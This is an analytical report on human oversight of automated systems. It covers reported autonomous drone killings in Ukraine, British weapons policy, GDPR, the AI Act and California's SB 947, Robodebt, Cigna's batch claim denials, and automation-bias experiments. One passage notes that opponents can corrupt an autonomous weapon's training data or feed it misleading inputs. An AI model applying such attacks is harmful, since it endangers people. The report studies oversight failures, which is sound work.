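New Scientist published the first on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The magazine's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said that in 2024 ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to an AI "Terminator Mode" to attack anything they found in a set area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all."

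There was no video, so nobody saw the attacks. People later flew other drones over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and Kokhanovskyy attributes the deaths to the ten quadcopters. This is plausible, but soldiers on an active front can die in many other ways, and no outside investigator appears to have confirmed the cause. Small Wars Journal covered the story with the caution "if true". It also reported that Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that will need a person only at the last step, so he has a commercial interest in the debate.

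A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions, according to UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*. He was speaking only for his pilots, so his statement does not contradict Kokhanovskyy's account of a single test.

The second report is better supported. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported in August that, according to Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage, operators had sent the drone to the station and software had then chosen the exact target. The software's designers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The Insider's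 *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* says the drone failed to steer round a building and exploded beside it.

The evidence for autonomy is partly indirect. Investigators found no antennas for remote control, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without antennas may be following a programmed route. An unencrypted computer module containing terrain images and code for the kinds of object to attack is stronger evidence. But The Insider places such computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones, and the two drones that New York Times reporters saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks. International Business Times says that debris from the July strike also contained one. If it did not, the conclusion about this drone rests on its resemblance to others. Rzeczpospolita quotes Kateryna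 Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, as calling the strike the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up. The Insider's version omits that condition.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describes the deaths as the first that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. On the reported facts, no human made the final choice of target, but people chose to attack a petrol station in a city. The strike also provides little evidence about whether the software recognises objects accurately, because the drone crashed before reaching the tanks. A pilot might have seen the three people and turned away, or flown the drone into the station more skilfully and killed more.

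### An enemy who accepts no limit

If one army waits for a person to decide and its opponent does not, the opponent acts first. The Cipher Brief's article on machine speed presents this as the context for the whole debate. Software can shorten the time an army needs to detect and understand an attack, but not the time a person needs to decide how to respond.

Britain's government has publicly acknowledged this pressure. Its 2022 policy said it was unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, a statement by British campaigners. In 2023 a defence minister told Parliament that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them", Forces News reported. But the 2025 strategic defence review warned that Britain's competitors were "unlikely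 to adhere to common ethical standards" for such technology, a line an MP quoted to ministers in Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems*. In February 2026 the Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems, according to TecnoAndroid.

A few months later, after a drone industry summit in Latvia, Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said that there must be a human in the loop but that Britain must be able to remove the person when required. His reason was that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. He added that some British missiles already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them, and insisted that his view fitted current policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that British officials were considering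 lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

Carns was right about the policy if "context-appropriate" human involvement can consist of a commander's decision to launch a missile into a particular area, since the policy would then already allow some weapons with nobody on the loop. If a person must judge each target, he was describing an exception that the policy does not contain.

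The government that took office later in 2026 has supported the same technology with money and diplomacy. On 24 August the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed a deal that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, put planned British spending on autonomous systems at over $6.6 billion by 2030 and call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use them. According to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*, Luke Pollard, a defence minister, has since told Parliament that weapons which detect, select and engage targets must still have "context-appropriate" human involvement. That phrase suggests the formal requirement is unchanged.

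The strength of the argument from adversaries depends on the task. If the enemy fires fast missiles, a defender who waits for a person to decide will lose. But if an enemy lets drones hunt people in a town, a defender doesn't have to do the same to survive, because he can shoot down the drones with supervised interceptors. Under the law of war, an army still has duties to civilians even if the other side ignores its own. Carns's wording also leaves room for a middle position, in which Britain builds weapons that could act alone and keeps that function switched off except in emergencies. But the people who want to use the function would probably also decide what counts as an emergency.

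### Arkin's case for machines without fear or anger

The arguments so far have been that the loss of human judgement is worth accepting in some battles. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks it might be no loss at all. In his 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, and in later papers, he argued that robots could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do.

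Soldiers who are unsure about an approaching figure may fire first because they want to live. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it wait, even if the enemy destroys it as a result. It also does not take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin also thought that a robot could avoid a common human error, in which people under stress notice only what fits their expectations. He thought it could combine more sensor readings than a person can and report crimes by the soldiers beside it. He expected robots to commit fewer unlawful killings than soldiers do, though not to be perfect, as with the checkpoint machine that wrongly kills four people where soldiers kill ten. He limited the claim to narrow missions and favoured a moratorium until engineers had met that standard, rather than a permanent ban.

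Soldiers do shoot the wrong people. In August 2009 Ramos's platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was close, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers from their own side, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

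This episode fits Arkin's account of human error less well than it first appears to. All of Ramos's information supported the same wrong conclusion, and he does not say that anger or panic drove the decision. A machine relying on the same reports could have made the same mistake, though Ramos thinks software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented it. He would have welcomed such a warning, but he still wants a person to decide.

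Soldiers feel compassion as well as anger and fear. Compassion can make them hold fire, and some refuse orders to kill civilians. The ten quadcopters in Kokhanovskyy's account felt no anger, yet he said of them that "everything it sees will be killed". A machine without feelings carries out the intentions of whoever programs it, so Arkin's proposal needs commanders who want restraint as well as engineers who can build it in. *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, a commentary from Queen Mary University of London, addresses the claim that autonomous weapons would be "precise, dispassionate and humane". Drawing on its author's work with the ethicist Neil Renic, it argues that the technology can instead erode moral restraint by replacing moral reasoning with technical processes.

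### No comparable error data

Arkin's claim is about rates, so researchers could in principle test it by comparing how soldiers and machines perform against similar enemies in similar places. Nobody has published such a comparison.

Some armies lack figures even for the civilian harm caused under human control. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises Britain's Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm, without which it can't show that a new weapon reduces it. The available figures for machines mostly measure something other than civilian harm. The 70–80% hit rate for terminal guidance is the share of drones that reach the target a pilot picked. If the pilot picks an ambulance, better guidance makes it more likely to be hit. The ten-quadcopter test produced no error rate, because nobody watched the drones or knows how many objects they considered.

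The Cipher Brief's article on machine speed, which argues for faster weapons, concedes that there is too little evidence to trust most of the autonomous systems that armed forces now field or plan. Arkin may still be right, but a government cannot yet use his argument to justify removing human control from attacks in towns, because the argument depends on a result that nobody has demonstrated.

### Escalation between machines

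A machine that is very accurate by itself may still be dangerous when it faces another machine. Suppose two opposing systems each take ten seconds to reply to the other, and each shot provokes an average of r shots in reply. After n replies, one mistaken shot has led to a volley of rⁿ shots. If r is 1.5, the volley after two minutes contains about 130 shots, before either side's commander has had time to telephone the other. If each reply had to wait ten minutes for an officer, neither side would have replied by then. When r is below 1, the exchange dies out at any speed.

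Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Trading programs helped cause the fall by repeatedly reacting to one another's sales, and an automatic five-second halt in one futures market helped stop it. Two hostile armies have no shared exchange that could impose such a halt, although they could build pauses into their own weapons.

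There is no known case of a war starting this way, and people can escalate a crisis without machines. The danger also varies with the weapon. A battery that shoots only at incoming missiles provokes little retaliation, because it doesn't attack whoever launched them. The risk is greater for weapons that automatically strike back at launchers, ships or troops, which are also the weapons that would need to respond fastest under the argument from adversaries.

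### One fault in a whole fleet

Soldiers make different mistakes at different times, but a thousand drones running the same software may all make the same mistake at once. If each of a thousand soldiers independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly attacking someone on a given day, they will make one wrongful attack a day on average, and more than six in a day about once in thirty years. If a thousand drones instead share a flaw that appears only in unusual light, on one day in a thousand, and makes each drone carry out one wrongful attack, the average is still one a day, but all thousand attacks happen on the same day.

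Arkin's proposed comparison of average error rates would find no difference between the two forces. An army could reduce the danger by running several versions of the software or limiting how many drones fly at once. Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every drone, while an army has to retrain soldiers one by one.

An enemy may find a flaw in an autonomous weapon before its owner does. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that an opponent can turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness by corrupting the data a system learns from or showing it misleading inputs. An opponent who captures one drone can study it and then recreate the conditions that make the others fail. Ukrainian specialists found that the Russian computer module they examined was unencrypted, and they could read from it which kinds of objects the drones would attack.

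## Human review of automated decisions about people, and the view that it gives false assurance

Banks automate loan decisions because software is cheaper than staff and can handle far more cases, whereas some weapons are automated to stop missiles or to work when radio links are jammed. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have responded by giving a person some part in automated decisions about loans, benefits and jobs. Depending on the rule, that person must approve the decision, may intervene, or acts only on appeal. Several researchers think these rules can do harm, because a reviewer who catches few errors may still make a bad system look safe.

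### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect in 2018. Its Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them, as refusing a loan typically does. Software may still decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A human must therefore normally take part before the decision is made, but under these two exceptions may review it only on appeal.

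Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough to avoid it, a company could pay someone to click "confirm". *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes guidance from European data protection authorities, meant to prevent this, that requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

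The EU's highest court dealt with a less obvious way around the article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender turned down an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied a negative score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The lender, which had made the decision about OQ, could not explain the score.

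Article 22 applies only to a decision that is solely automated and has serious effects. The dispute was over whether a score can be a decision, according to the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023). The judges relied on the German court's finding, quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, that a poor score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that they also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it. The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allows such scoring, according to the law firm Michalsons.

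After this ruling, having a lender's employee who nearly always follows the score does not exempt the scoring from Article 22. But the judges set no figure for "strongly". A loan officer who departs from the score in one case in a hundred probably draws on it strongly, but it is much less clear whether one who departs from it in one case in four does. The test also measures how far people rely on a score, which they may do heavily because the score is good.

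### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most software that assesses creditworthiness, eligibility for benefits or job applicants. Its Article 14 covers human oversight in five paragraphs:

1. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.
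3. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider builds them in, specifies them for the organisation that uses the system, or does both.
4. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.
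5. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Only the fifth paragraph of Article 14 requires anyone to approve a particular result. The rest of the article requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that they look at every case. Another article requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case. The duty on automation bias is also modest, since an overseer can be well aware of the tendency and still give in to it.

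None of this yet applies to a bank or a benefits office. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Act does not cover systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

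### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone deciding whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Having a caseworker only confirm what the software proposes would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

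But failing the test now matters less, because the Act generally allows organisations to make significant decisions by software alone, with tighter restrictions where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it, so in most cases a human has to act only on appeal. The Act also lets a minister specify by regulation which kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement, so a future government could relax the test without a new Act.

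### California's law on firing by software

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. A year earlier he had vetoed a broader bill, saying it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The vetoed bill would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. SB 947 covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees (National Law Review, 2026, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*).

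From 1 July 2027, the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence. A reviewer who finds from the file that the employee was on protected leave must reject the flag.

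The weak point is that the reviewer may corroborate the output with the data behind it instead of other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews. If software flags a warehouse worker as slow because her scanner was broken for half a shift, a reviewer who checks the scanner log will find the same low count and may regard the flag as confirmed, whereas asking the shift manager would reveal the broken scanner. An earlier draft required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but the enacted version does not.

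The employer must then tell the worker in writing that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, even if the reviewer only looked at the log. But once a worker shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

| Rule | What a human must do |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, by default | Take a real part before the decision |
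| GDPR, Article 22, contract and consent exceptions | Act on appeal |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to intervene; two people must approve a biometric match |
| UK Act of 2025, for most decisions | Act on appeal |
| California's SB 947, if the employer relies primarily on software | Corroborate before the employer disciplines or fires anyone |

### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He found that 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. In his view, all three approaches rely on people for oversight that most research suggests they do badly.

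Green points out that an agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do. The agency then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Officials who defer to the algorithm will miss its errors, and those who overrule it often do so in the wrong cases. Green cites American judges who detained defendants despite recommendations to release them.

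Green's more original claim is that even when human oversight fails, a rule promising it lets an agency use an algorithm that it would otherwise have had to defend or drop. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of concerns about errors and bias in software that predicts reoffending, but it allowed judges to consult one such tool, COMPAS, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that is not allowed to change any sentence cannot improve sentencing, which leaves no reason to consult it.

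Green would require agencies to justify the tool first. An agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that staff can actually oversee it in the way proposed, with experiments to support this. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. He points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the human role would depend on how reliable the algorithm is and how much the decision calls for individual judgement:

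| | Little need for judgement | Great need for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Less reliable algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More reliable algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

So Green would not keep a human in every decision. He thinks too much human involvement can make a reliable algorithm's routine decisions worse.

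One objection is that officials may make more mistakes without the tool. The same objection applies to Khlaaf's position on targeting. Green accepts that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants. He puts the burden of proof on the agency because existing research indicates that oversight is more likely to fail than succeed. The burden also seems fair because a benefit claimant cannot choose a different agency.

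Another objection is that reviewers do more than check predictions. A claimant who appeals may bring a hospital letter that the software never had, which gives the caseworker who reads it an advantage. This is a good reason to keep appeals even where routine checking fails. But Green notes that many people lack the means or knowledge to appeal, and that the harm may already have happened by the time anyone reviews the decision.

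His remedy could also become a formality. An agency that can get caseworkers to approve the software's decisions automatically can probably also produce a persuasive report, and city councillors may know less about the software than the caseworkers do. Public review at least gives the decision to people who can reject the whole system, which a caseworker handling a single file cannot do.

### Who takes the blame

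Oversight rules also affect who is held responsible for a failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for the failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her best example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the aircraft handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated systems. One of them wrongly raised the nose, and the aircraft stalled. Its angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds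 after the sensors froze. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

Green describes a similar case in policing. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, and the companies behind the system blamed its users. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so detectives, who had not chosen it, would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches.

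Elish studied how the press and public assign blame, and she does not claim to describe legal liability. A handful of accidents can't show how often operators take the blame unfairly. She says that automation has made flying much safer overall. She also includes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the software and not the technicians, who had no way of seeing a fault that took months of inquiry to find. She expects operators to take the blame mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Harm from benefits software usually comes to light slowly, so caseworkers may be safer from public blame than pilots, though a manager can still discipline them.

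### "Humanwashing"

In *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), four British researchers criticise the phrase "human in the loop" itself. They compare its use in marketing to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how good their products are for the environment. A supplier who advertises a human in the loop suggests that the system is safe without having to say what that human does.

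Part of their argument is about where the phrase "in the loop" came from. Engineers who designed remotely controlled robots drew a loop in which sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to the motors. A person in that loop could steer the robot. A system that scores job applicants has no such return path, because information comes in from many places and a decision goes out. They also point out that in ordinary speech, keeping someone "in the loop" means telling them what is going on, usually without expecting them to do anything. A buyer may therefore think the supplier is promising control when it is offering only information.

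Wilson and colleagues want anyone who encounters the phrase to ask what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence supports the claim. If the human has no evident effect, they think the claim is probably humanwashing. These are good questions to put to a supplier, and they don't depend on the paper's point about robots. The phrase can still be useful if it has a fixed meaning, even when there is no literal feedback loop. The paper is a short position piece. Surveys of working reviewers would show how common humanwashing is, but they are still only planned.

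### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The scheme, which involved no AI, took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly across the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher than the reported income, the person had to explain the difference or face a debt.

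Averaging income over the year fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits in the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $300 a fortnight (an invented rule, simpler than the real ones), she appears to have been overpaid $350 in each of the 13 fortnights, and the government would demand $4,550 that she never owed.

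Compliance officers had previously investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. The scheme largely removed that step and left people to find their own payslips, which were sometimes years old. At the scheme's height, the department started about 20,000 cases a week, roughly as many as its officers had previously handled in a year. The judge Bernard Murphy, who approved a settlement in June 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

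A human check would have helped only if the officer used the payslips. An officer who approved the averaged figure would have produced the same false debt. The royal commission also found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that debts calculated this way might be unlawful without new legislation. This supports Green's proposal, because a duty to publish the legal case for the method before using it might have stopped the scheme before any letters were sent.

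### Cigna

At the American health insurer Cigna, a doctor approved every denial. Insurance laws in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 through a system called PXDX. Internal records showed that the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month.

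According to Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023), which reproduces part of the investigation, an algorithm picked out claims in which the diagnosis did not match the tests that Cigna accepts for it. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that fifty denials took about ten seconds. "We literally click and submit," said the doctor, who is also quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

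Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PXDX to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, according to ProPublica. The company also said it was "incorrect" that the system lets doctors reject claims without examining them, ProPublica reported, but repeatedly declined to answer further questions. Two members have since sued Cigna in California, accusing it of failing to review claims properly, according to The Hospitalist.

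The figures don't show how many denials were wrong. A mismatch between a diagnosis and a test may be a good reason to refuse payment, and a doctor who opened the file might often have agreed with the denial. Still, 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each come to 100 hours of doctors' time in two months, which is hard to describe as medical review. Officially, Cigna had a doctor in the loop for each denial, while Robodebt had mostly taken officers out. In both, an error was likely to stand unless the person affected noticed it and complained. Former employees said Cigna knew that many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than appeal.

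A former official told ProPublica that the team had worried about a "legal gray zone" with PXDX, and that the company's legal department had sent the idea back "saying it was OK". An internal justification may therefore offer little protection, which is presumably why Green wants it to be public.

### What would have made review real

A real review of each of Cigna's 300,000 claims, at five minutes per claim, would have taken 25,000 hours, or full-time work for about 78 doctors over those two months. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $12.50 per claim, on claims typically worth a few hundred dollars. Cigna could have afforded this, but it would also have had to pay each claim that a doctor found had been wrongly denied. A company that profits from its errors has little reason to pay someone to find them, so a regulator would probably have to require a minimum amount of review.

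The reviewer also needs information that the software did not have. Robodebt reviewers needed payslips, Cigna's needed the patient's file, and the warehouse worker's reviewer needed to talk to the shift manager. Extra time helps little without this information. An officer who spent an hour on the averaged income figure would have learned nothing about the fortnights when the student had no work.

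Cigna's doctors presumably had the authority to refuse, since state law made the denial depend on them, but this evidently changed little when they did not open the files. Using that authority may also take extra effort. Green reports that some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval whenever staff override an algorithm. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes overriding the algorithm more work than agreeing with it, which takes one click. An agency could remove the imbalance by asking for brief reasons whether staff agree or disagree.

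Explicit penalties, such as ranking reviewers by speed or marking them down for disagreeing, would discourage them even more. California's law forbids retaliation against an employee who alleges a violation or helps enforce the law, but it does not expressly protect a reviewer for reaching a conclusion the employer dislikes.

Regulators cannot tell whether these conditions exist by counting how often reviewers overturn the software's recommendations. British and European data protection authorities warn in their guidance that if reviewers agree with the software too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. But suppose 200 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong. A perfect reviewer would overturn those 200. One who overturned 200 at random would on average correct four errors and create 196 new ones, leaving 392 mistakes. Both reviewers disagree with the software 2% of the time, so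 someone has to re-examine a sample of the cases independently to tell them apart.

Even an excellent reviewer could have done little to protect people from Robodebt, because the fault was in the method. An officer who corrected ten debts a day, 220 days a year, would have needed almost 200 years to get through 433,000 people. Reviewers who keep finding the same fault need a way to get the whole system stopped. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop function, but a scheme as simple as Robodebt, which only divided annual income by 26, would probably fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

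## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

Unlike the Robodebt scheme, many automated systems make scattered mistakes that a person checking each output could in principle catch. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how often people catch such mistakes. The rate depends heavily on what other information the person can see, how much time they have and how often the machine is right.

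### Eighty students and a fallible computer

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft, as Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. They kept it on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

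Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

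Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for those without it. They gained more on the 88 events where the aid was right than they lost on the 12 where it was wrong. The aid was worth having if all errors are equally serious, but it may not have been if one of the new errors is shutting down a healthy engine.

Doubting the aid did not protect the students much. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, but they still relied on it. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

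Professionals have made the same mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes airline pilots on simulated flights. When the computer falsely announced an engine fire, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine without confirming the fire from the five other indicators. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions were also likely to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. Asking reviewers whether they checked the machine's output is therefore a poor way to find out whether they did.

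### How a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado

The students could have looked at a gauge. The American soldiers who shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003 had much less to look at. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official British inquiry, which reconstructed the events:

1. Before take-off, ground crew tested the encrypted transponder that identifies the jet as friendly, and it worked. Later it failed, most likely because it lost power. The cockpit gave no warning of this, so the two airmen did not know.
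2. Returning from Iraq, the jet began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer was looking for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Its criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were therefore very broad, and the descending jet met them.
3. The battery sent the jet an identification signal and got no reply. It could not use a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, because nobody had loaded those codes.
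4. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of who was flying where.
5. The crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Both airmen died instantly.

The Patriot crew approved the shot, but nearly everything it knew about the target came from the system that had made the mistake. The inquiry found that the army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that the training did not focus on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the object had been a missile.

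The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. Automation bias is therefore too simple an explanation for the deaths. Even a crew that distrusted its screen would have needed other evidence, most of which was unavailable because of the missing codes and radios.

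Eleven days later, Patriots destroyed the US Navy F-18 described earlier, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In this case the soldiers had broken launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The investigation also found that two separate batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Agreement between two batteries is weak confirmation when both use the same kind of equipment to monitor the same airspace.

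CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* counted White's death as the third known time in the war that a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy. Three failures do not give an error rate, because there is no count of the false tracks that crews recognised and left alone. People sometimes overrule an alarm correctly. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw warnings of an American nuclear attack and rightly judged them false. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, an essay on the psychology of supervision, Hallsworth uses the case to argue that good supervisors know their instruments can mislead them, which is nearly the opposite of what the Patriot crews had learned.

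### Friend or enemy in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a similar task on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. A supposed team member, either an AI or a human analyst, gave an opinion, and participants could then change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the opinion was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

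Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The advice was often right, though, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake. An appendix to the paper examines whether people who had done badly in the practice rounds corrected an error or introduced one when they changed an answer. About half of the changes were corrections among those who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew most. This suggests that knowledge helps people decide which advice to take, but the researchers could not assign knowledge at random, and people who know a lot about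 AI may differ in other ways.

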